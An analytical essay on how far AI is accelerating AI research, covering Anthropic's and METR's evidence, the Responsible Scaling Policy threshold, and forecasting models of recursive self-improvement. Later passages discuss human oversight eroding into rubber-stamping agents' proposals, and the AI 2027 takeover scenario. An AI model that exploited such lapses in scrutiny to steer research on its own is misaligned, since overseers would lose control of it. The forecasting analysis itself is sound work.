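Winning more than half does not show that a model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had gone wrong. Suppose a model and a researcher are equally good, and rank every step that either might take from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Over all moments, each would average ½. Keeping only the moments when the researcher's step ranked below ½ lowers the researcher's average to ¼, and the model then wins with probability

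1 − ¼ = 75%.

On these assumptions, even Mythos Preview did worse than an equally good model would. But the example treats the two choices as independent. If the same clues tend to make both wrong, an equally good model would win less often, and 64% might be enough to match it.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. There the models won only about 20% of the time. If a share w of all moments are detours and the rest are strong steps, Mythos Preview's overall rate of winning is

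0.64w + 0.20(1 − w),

which reaches 50% only when w is about 68%. Mythos Preview would therefore match the researchers overall only if two thirds of their decisions were detours, which is hard to believe of people who get much done. The calculation is rough, since it leaves out ordinary steps that were neither strong nor weak, and the 20% is not a separate figure for Mythos Preview.

The judge also had hindsight, which helped the model when the researcher's step had gone wrong, because nobody had tried the model's step and it had no visible failures. At the strong moments, hindsight helped the researcher instead. The model's low score at those moments shows that the judge doesn't automatically prefer a suggestion from another Claude, but it can't show how the untried suggestions would have worked out.

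The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same moments. The 13-point improvement in five months is probably real, although the margin of error is about 12 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. Successive Opus models showed no comparable progress on TASTE's research proposals, possibly because a proposal contains only an idea, without the logs and earlier results that a model can use in a session.

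The test measures experimental judgement, since the researcher had already chosen the problem. Spotting a detour resembles recognising a dead end, but over a session of hours rather than a project of months. Anthropic calls the result an early signal and claims nothing stronger about problem choice. It writes that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to choose goals, and that people are still better at judging which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. This admission deserves some weight, because Anthropic sees far more of Claude's work than any outsider and has commercial reasons to make Claude look capable. But the article gives no figures for the size of the gap or how fast it is closing.

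### Success rates, code and staff estimates

Most of the other figures in the article concern tactical skill. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The models must choose which changes to try, so the test requires some experimental judgement, but a program scores every attempt.

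In May, Claude succeeded in 76% of Claude Code sessions that Anthropic classed as "open-ended", meaning the problem had no clear specification. That was up 50 percentage points in six months. In one example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the responsible debugging flag in about two hours. Claude had to work out its own method, but an engineer had given it the problem and everyone knew what a solution would look like. The success rate is also an imperfect measure of progress. Another Claude model grades the sessions, counting one as successful if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections, so the rate could rise because users check less carefully. It could also understate progress if people hand over harder problems as models improve.

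Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code by May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that if the new code matches the old in quality and verbosity, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Verbosity is an obvious weak point, since the real increase in code would be half as large if the model used twice as many lines to do the same job.

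Staff estimates are higher. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic details, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent on their answers. In May, METR (2026) raised similar objections to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also cited its earlier research, which found that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are difficult to get.

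Even an accurate estimate would say little about judgement. Suppose AI can speed up a fraction f of a researcher's work by a factor k and leaves the rest unchanged. The researcher then works faster overall by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

A fourfold gain requires f to be at least 75%, however large k is. A twelvefold gain, which staff reported in October, requires at least 92%. Either gain is possible without better strategic judgement if choosing problems already took little of the researcher's time. Anthropic's article assumes that setting direction makes up less than 10% of the work. Choosing a problem may take only an afternoon, but it can determine whether the next six months of work are useful.

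Faster work can also make good choices more valuable. Anthropic reports that its employees now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations with Claude than the company can pursue. Producing more of them doesn't give the company more computing power, so someone has to choose which to pursue.

### How much of the work AI leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its R&D Automation Index to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

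This is a striking rise, but a share can grow without people handing over any of their decisions. Suppose people lead 99 pieces of work and Claude leads one. If people go on leading all 99 and Claude takes on 34 more that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share rises to

35 / (99 + 35) = 26%.

Some of Claude's work at Anthropic is of this kind. In April it shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The share could be quite different if measured by hours or by the importance of the work.

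The index provides evidence mainly about tactical skill and experimental judgement. An agent that leads a piece of work presumably plans it and decides what to try next. But a person may have chosen the project, and the agent's supervisor may still decide when to stop. To assess strategic judgement, we would need to know who chose the projects and how often supervisors redirected them.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that "people still set our research priorities", so the definition leaves out strategic judgement.

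The claim is also weaker than it sounds for tactical work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene. An intervention is evidence about an agent's judgement if the person had to tell it that it was testing the wrong hypothesis, but not if they only restored its access to a server. OpenAI could use its logs to separate these cases, and counting them over successive models would give better evidence on judgement than the success rate.

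Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which would mean that gains on benchmarks were not carrying over to work in the company's own laboratory. OpenAI's later estimates suggest otherwise, since the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents complete doubled between March and October. The two sets of results may cover different kinds of task, so Naam may still have read the earlier ones correctly. Either way, people had set the tasks, so the dispute is mostly about tactical skill.

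### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic more closely than any other outsider that has published its findings. It worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared a week later. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staffing data, internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. They also interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

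Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index assumes that a model with capability C will, on a benchmark of difficulty D, get an expected score of

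1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a says how sharply scores rise with capability. Fitting this curve to all the scores at once gives each model a value of C, even if no two models took exactly the same tests. Since October 2025, the values for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the most important uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. An index of this kind also has no natural unit, so whether the step between two recent models is larger than the step between two older ones depends on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points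 out that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger than it is.

METR's judgement also draws on evidence that readers can't see. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that evidence was removed and to describe how much its conclusions depend on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

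The answer therefore depends partly on how far METR can be trusted. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to models. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's earlier evidence, and according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its team had not expected to find much acceleration. These are good reasons to believe that METR reported what it saw, but weaker reasons to believe the number, because the team disagreed internally and METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

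### Whether more computing explains the gain

One objection is that Anthropic may simply have used more computing power. A larger training run usually produces a better model, whether or not AI helped with the research. This explanation remains possible because, as thezvi concedes, the public models are consistent with a single large jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

METR had scores for three newer models that Anthropic had not released, the last of which finished training in September or October. Their scores continue the faster trend, so a one-time jump is less plausible. METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute may have grown a great deal, but it was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up.

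Outsiders cannot check this conclusion against the full data. It also concerns only the computing used to train models, but laboratories use computing for experiments too. More computing for experiments would let researchers test more ideas even if AI gave them no help.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might also have played a part. METR thinks such factors mattered a good deal in late 2025, but it subjectively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI adds 80% of the old rate and everything else adds 20%. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasons that the other factors could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the argument. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably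 the biggest factor.

### Faster research with people in charge

METR's result bears on tactical skill because the index measures well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer ones. The help AI gives Anthropic's researchers also seems mainly tactical. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions, though there are signs that this will soon change. McCandlish says AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

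One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Searching through more ideas partly replaces judgement, as in Anthropic's alignment studies, but here people still supply many of the ideas and interpret the results.

The October estimates of a twelvefold gain in personal productivity come from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. They don't necessarily contradict a doubling for the company as a whole. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Better algorithms are only one source of better models, so a doubling that comes from research alone requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms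 in turn takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × experimental computing).

If experimental computing stays the same, speeding up discovery two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra suggests about ten times, because good ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. That is close to what the staff reported, but agreement between a loose poll and a simple model is only weak confirmation.

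Her formula also implies that we can't tell from acceleration alone which skill is improving. Suppose better-chosen experiments count as extra computing, as they do in TasteVal's compute multiplier. For discovery to go 2.5 times as fast, the product under the root must rise by a factor of 6.25. That could come from 6.25 times as much labour, or from about three times as much labour and experiments chosen well enough to count as twice the computing. In the second case experimental judgement would have improved considerably, but the company's rate of progress would be the same.

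### Anthropic's own statements

METR's figure is close to estimates that Anthropic had already made. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic considered the estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

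| Statement | Speed of progress compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Less than 2 times |
| August risk report, private version | Just below 2 times |
| September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR, November | About 2 times, and 1.9 on Anthropic's index |

The figures for the two system cards, the technical reports Anthropic publishes with its models, come from thezvi. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 is not good evidence of a trend. The September figure is a lower bound, and METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

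The difference between "just below" and "about" two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve, has a threshold at two. The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it, although METR agrees with Anthropic that those models posed little risk of catastrophe.

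Cotra goes further and concludes from METR's study that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of the central estimate, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate in the earlier period, while METR's is an average over 19 months that may have been unusually slow. With a faster baseline, the factor could still be below two. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis.

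The policy's threshold is based on how fast capabilities improve. Anthropic could reach twice the old speed with people still deciding on every project, so crossing the threshold would not mean that Claude had learned to choose research problems.

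## What the answer does to forecasts of AI progress

How much faster AI research can go while people still choose the projects depends on how much of the work their choices take up. The usual calculation is the bottleneck formula, applied earlier to Anthropic's staff estimates. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

With f = 0.7 and s = 10, research goes 2.7 times faster. Infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1/0.3, or 3.3, because people would still need 30% of the original time.

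| Share of work automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If one forecaster expects people to keep 30% of the work and another expects 1%, their estimates of the most that agents could speed up AI research as a whole can differ by a factor of 30, even if they agree about how fast agents will code.

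The formula counts hours, so it measures judgement badly. An agent that instantly chose the wrong research direction would count as a small gain.

It also assumes that every kind of work stays in fixed proportion. In practice people do more of whatever has become cheap, for instance by running ten crude experiments instead of thinking for a week about one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, allows a little of this substitution between coding tasks. Applied to research as a whole, its setting would change the formula to

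speed-up = ((1 − f) + f × s^(−2/3))^(−3/2).

The first example then gives 3.3 instead of 2.7. The ceiling rises from 3.3 to 6.1, so a modest change in how people can rearrange their work nearly doubles it.

Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot takes the low ones first, its early harvest is a poor guide to how much it will pick from the rest of the tree. The formula also describes a single moment, but better research produces better models, which then do more research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models that loop with a delay before each improvement helps researchers, losses along the way, and a frontier that gets harder to advance.

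### Judgement as a multiplier on experiments

Suppose a laboratory's GPUs can run 1,000 experiments a month, of which 20 lead to an improvement. Agents that write code instantly can keep the GPUs busy but can't raise that limit. If choosing experiments better raises the number of useful ones to 40, the laboratory progresses twice as fast on the same hardware. Judgement then matters because it affects the value of every experiment, even if it takes few hours.

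The AI Futures model treats it this way. It sets

research effort = taste × experiment throughput,

where throughput depends on coding labour and experimental computing. Its authors are very unsure how far coding alone could take a laboratory. Their 90% interval for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 times to about 200 times. Near the lower end, almost all further acceleration has to come from better judgement or more chips.

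The effect of better judgement on a forecast depends on where the model applies the multiplier. Cotra's formula takes the speed of discovery to be the square root of labour times computing. Choosing experiments twice as well counts as doubling the computing, so it speeds up discovery by a factor of 1.4. In the AI Futures model, doubling taste doubles research effort. Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 on TasteVal would therefore speed up discovery by a factor of about 1.5 in Cotra's formula, and entering it directly as "taste" in the AI Futures model would overstate its effect.

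### From an automated coder to automated taste

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that produced AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues built the newer model, which has three stages, to replace the calculations behind that scenario.

In the first stage, the model extrapolates METR's time horizon until it reaches a length the forecasters think would correspond to an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. The horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Slower growth in chips therefore delays the Automated Coder, and AI's help with research brings it forward.

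The second stage automates research taste, which the forecasters define as setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, so a single number covers both strategic and experimental judgement. The median researcher at a company has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. An AI moves up this scale by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. It replaces each researcher it overtakes, and the company's taste is the average over whoever remains. Replacing the weakest researchers makes little difference at first, but the gains grow as the AI overtakes better ones. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human.

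By the third stage people no longer contribute, and faster coding helps less and less because experimental computing is scarce. Progress then depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Let S be software efficiency, and let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. Let β measure how quickly improvements get harder. With the hardware fixed, taste grows in proportion to S^m, and

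growth rate of S ∝ taste × S^(−β) = S^(m − β).

If m is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity, since neither faster coding nor more chips contribute to it. Each doubling of taste takes b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(β/m − 1).

Their median case has m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, so b is 1.2 and progress from taste alone gradually slows. In 38% of their simulations, b is below 1 and progress speeds up. The table keeps β at 0.315 and varies m.

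| m | b | Time for five doublings of taste, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.49 | 12.9 years |
| 0.248 | 1.21 | 7.5 years |
| 0.315 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 0.40 | 0.86 | 3.8 years |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | 2.8 years |

These times are only illustrative, because the full model also includes growing computing power and an upper limit on taste. But they show that raising m by about a quarter is enough to turn a slowing process into a steady one, and that raising it further makes the process accelerate.

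### Which assumptions carry the result

The forecast date of the Automated Coder depends mostly on whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last, and hardly at all on judgement. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa objects that this one parameter can move the date from 2028 to 2049, and that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value.

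The speed of later progress depends heavily on m, which nobody had measured as of 2025. The forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. They also set up their simulations so that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in taste. That is the assumption in dispute, and it is one reason simulations with an early Automated Coder also tend to have a rapid takeoff.

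TasteVal now allows a rough check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Effective compute would then double nearly four times a year. TasteVal's compute multiplier also doubles about four times a year, which would put m at about 1.1. Cotra's formula takes the square root of the multiplier, which lowers m to about 0.5. Using the quality of the models' final results instead, which doubles only once every 14.6 months, gives 0.2. The feedback loop is explosive above a threshold of 0.315 and fades below it, so the same runs imply either outcome, depending on the unit. None of the three values covers the part of taste that sets research directions.

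The scale for taste becomes doubtful beyond the human range. If each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 45 times as well as a median researcher. Nobody knows whether experiments that much better exist. Averaging over researchers is also questionable, because at most companies a few people set the direction for everyone else. An AI that surpassed the median researcher could take over hundreds of small decisions without making the few that matter most.

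The forecasters are open about how much they rely on intuition. In December 2025 Lifland set his median forecast at mid-2032, later than the late 2030 his simulations gave, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. He also raised the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production. Kokotajlo has little trust in the model's dates and even less in its estimates of takeoff speed.

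Kwa's own model is a useful comparison because it has 8 parameters instead of 33 and no separate research taste. It assumes that AI never automates quite all of AI research, and that people's output is therefore multiplied by 1/(1 − f). At 99% automation that is a hundredfold increase in labour. Research output rises much less, because it depends on labour raised to a small power. With an exponent of 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, the increase is

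100^0.2 ≈ 2.5.

Growth in computing drives much of the remaining progress, and the median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa concludes that extremely powerful AI is likely by the mid-2030s even without superhuman research taste. If he is right, weak strategic judgement would delay such systems by a few years at most.

Kwa's model still includes some judgement, though. He regards early research taste as "continuous with the planning involved in coding" and ignores the more advanced kind. An AI that does 99% of research must make many decisions, so the model assumes that everyday judgement improves along with coding, and that people can supply whatever is missing in the remaining 1% of the work.

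### The forecasters' move to 2027

During 2026 the AI Futures forecasters repeatedly brought their dates forward. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their use of the time horizon had "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They project uplift minus one, so going from 1.5 to 2 counts as a doubling. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but it measures engineers' speed and is no more informative about judgement than the time horizon was.

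The largest change came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from it that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its rate without AI, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, previously gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They published quickly and warn of possible errors, but think these are very unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

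By the bottleneck formula, a speed-up of 1.7 requires AI to take over only about 41% of the work, which could all be tactical. METR's finding therefore supports a faster rise in effective compute, but it doesn't confirm how much taste each doubling of effective compute brings. The forecast for 2027 depends on both. It requires AI to match the best human researchers at setting directions as well as choosing experiments, because otherwise a company would have good reason to keep its leading researchers.

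thezvi, summarising METR's conclusions, reports that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This would be important evidence about judgement if METR had looked for a shortage of it, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That leaves more room for a missing ability, though thezvi considers it a clear mistake to dismiss 2027.

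Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, has also warned of rapid progress. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. The comparison is reasonable for the many parts of AI research where experiments quickly return a score, but it is weaker for choosing problems, since people posed the mathematical problems that AI solved.

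### Feedback loops and narrow capability

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research could keep accelerating without further growth in staff or computing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It is a stricter condition than METR's doubling, because Anthropic's staff and computing were growing while its progress sped up. Even complete automation of research might not meet it, since each new idea could still take more effort than the last.

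Their test multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

(growth of algorithmic efficiency / growth of research effort) × (gain in research effort per capability point) × (capability points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e).

Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both growth rates in the first bracket are threefold a year, so their ratio is 1. The last quantity is about 6.5, estimated from how scores rise with training compute. Each capability point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

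They estimate that the true figure has been at most about 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out at

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087 per point.

They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate and so conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

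That conclusion depends on rough inputs. In one estimate the paper cites, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. The first bracket would then be 2.1 and the threshold about 7% instead of 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) reports that two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress.

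The October poll at Anthropic shows how quickly the answer could change. If productivity really rose from four to twelve times its level without AI, as reported, the gain since March would exceed 15% per point unless the company's models had improved by more than about seven points. The poll is weak evidence, and staff productivity is only one part of research effort, so this is more a reason to collect better data than to think the loop has closed.

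Judgement affects the link that the authors are least sure of. Cunningham and colleagues name "lack of taste" as a reason human labour might remain a bottleneck. Under the bottleneck formula, if 70% of the work is automated, doubling AI's speed from 10 to 20 times a person's makes research 10% faster, but doubling it from 100 to 200 times adds only 1%. To keep the loop going, more capable models have to take over more of the work, eventually including the decisions.

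The paper distinguishes *narrow* capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from *broad* capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. A company could therefore improve its algorithms at an increasing rate while its models gained little skill at work that is hard to verify. This distinction differs from the one between tactical skill and strategic judgement. If finding better algorithms requires choosing good research problems, then choosing them well is a narrow capability, and without it even a narrow acceleration would eventually stop.

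The speed-up from AI agents could be short-lived. Suppose half of a model's training cost comes from code that agents can easily test and improve, and the other half from design choices that take a long training run to evaluate. Eliminating the first half would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in running trained models more efficiently, and less with new architectures. But they think a system that optimises benchmarks might find a method that lets models learn efficiently from new experience, and its narrow progress would then spread to other areas. They leave the modelling of research taste and vision to future work, so their calculation does not show whether agents will develop them.

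### What the other forecasts need to be true

Jack Clark's forecast relies on tests of judgement more directly than most. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) quotes him in October as thinking it "more likely" that full recursive self-improvement would become possible in 2027, where he had previously favoured 2028. His reasons were the year's creative-seeming mathematics and TasteVal's three-month doubling. He also quotes TasteVal's description of what it measures, which is judgement on "a fixed research problem".

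His forecast therefore needs a further assumption, either that the ability to choose problems will follow soon after creativity and experimental judgement, or that building a successor does not require much of that ability. There is little evidence so far for the first. The second is plausible for the next generation or two, since a company could apply a known recipe with more computing and hundreds of small improvements, each of which can be scored. It becomes less plausible the longer the process continues, because at some point the recipe will stop producing gains and somebody will have to decide what to try instead.

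Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who led the shadow evaluation and write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, are sceptical that AI will soon start improving itself rapidly. The failures in their evaluation imply a delay of years only if newer models keep failing in the same way and AI research depends more on open-ended projects than on problems with a score. Even Narayanan is unsure about the first condition. The second may be false at companies that can turn much of their research into well-specified tasks. If so, their scepticism would hold for science in general but not for the next few generations of AI models.

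Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, argues that the debate mixes up two processes. In *weak recursion*, a technology helps produce better versions of itself, as iron tools helped make more iron and railways carried the materials for new track. In *strong recursion*, a technology plans and develops its successor on its own, which he thinks has never happened. He considers METR's study good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic but almost no evidence of strong recursion, because people probably specified most of the tasks on which progress has sped up.

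Ball still expects that weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than ever before. This could happen without strategic judgement from AI, as long as there are enough people to choose directions for a growing number of agents. In an earlier essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he distinguishes faster progress of the familiar kind from a change in what AI is. It would be much harder to get such a change from agents that only carry out people's plans, unless they came across it while optimising something else.

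His distinction is more useful for questions of control than for predicting speed. If people kept 1% of the work and made every important decision, the process would still be weak recursion, but by the bottleneck formula research could go up to 100 times faster. At that speed, they would have to make a year's worth of decisions in under four days. They would probably start approving the agents' proposals without much scrutiny, and the agents would then be choosing the research directions whether or not they were good at it.

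## Designing a study that could settle the question

Forecasts of rapid progress assume that agents will learn to choose research directions much as they learned to code. On the *transfer view*, training that improves coding also improves strategic judgement, while on the *scoring view* it improves only decisions that a program can score. To test the assumption, a study would have to score each new model on coding, experiments and problem choice over many releases, after both sides had stated their predictions. Neither side seems to have published any, so those in the table are inferred from the arguments about training.

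| Scored at each release | Transfer view | Scoring view |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical skill | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |
| Experimental judgement on fixed problems | Keeps rising | Keeps rising, because these decisions have a score |
| Strategic judgement, on choices that no company trains for | Rises at the same releases as coding | Stays flat |
| Strategic judgement, after a company trains on similar choices | Rises, and other kinds of choice improve too | Rises on those choices only |

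Only the last two rows can settle the dispute, and they need a more precise measure of judgement than TASTE's 92 pairs provide.

### Which models to test and how to score them

The study needs many releases because the sharpest test is whether judgement improves at the same releases as coding. Suppose the gains in coding and in judgement from one model to its successor have a true correlation of r. At 5% significance and 80% power, the study needs about

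(2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

such steps, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. That is 29 steps for r = 0.5 and 14 for r = 0.7, and errors in the scores push both numbers up. TASTE's nineteen models include only five steps between successive models of the same line, four of them between Claude Opus models. A larger study would have to pool several companies' models and include older ones.

The study could hold tactical skill fixed by giving every model the same Coder, as TasteVal does. The model under test would choose the problem and decide when to stop, and the Coder would do the engineering. Some runs should use a stronger Coder, since whether an ambitious project is a good choice may depend on whether the Coder can finish it.

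People can also do the engineering. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave each of 43 researchers a randomly chosen idea to carry out. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas and experts had written 19. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. Reviewers found the code equally good in both groups and the projects almost equally faithful to the original ideas, so uneven execution probably doesn't explain the results.

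Those results suggest that experts' opinions of untried ideas are an unreliable reference. Before anyone had carried out the ideas, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.4 out of 10 and the experts' ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the averages were 3.4 and 4.0. The final difference could be due to chance, but scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas.

Jaffe and Sherburn note that TASTE collects judgements in advance but scores them against experts' preferences, while most other tests of research judgement use finished papers. A better study would record models' and experts' choices in advance, then score both against what happened.

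### Blinding, leaked answers and delay

Si and colleagues could hide the source of an idea because people wrote all the papers. Reviewers may well recognise an agent's prose, so a study of agents' papers could have one model rewrite every paper, human or AI, in the same style. Human readers are not very good at identifying authors. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), twenty graduate researchers saw a title, an abstract and five possible authors, and tended to consider several of them plausible. But the paper argues that language models can undermine author anonymity, so reviewers should not use them. Reviewers should also guess which papers came from an AI, so that the researchers running the study can check whether scores follow those guesses.

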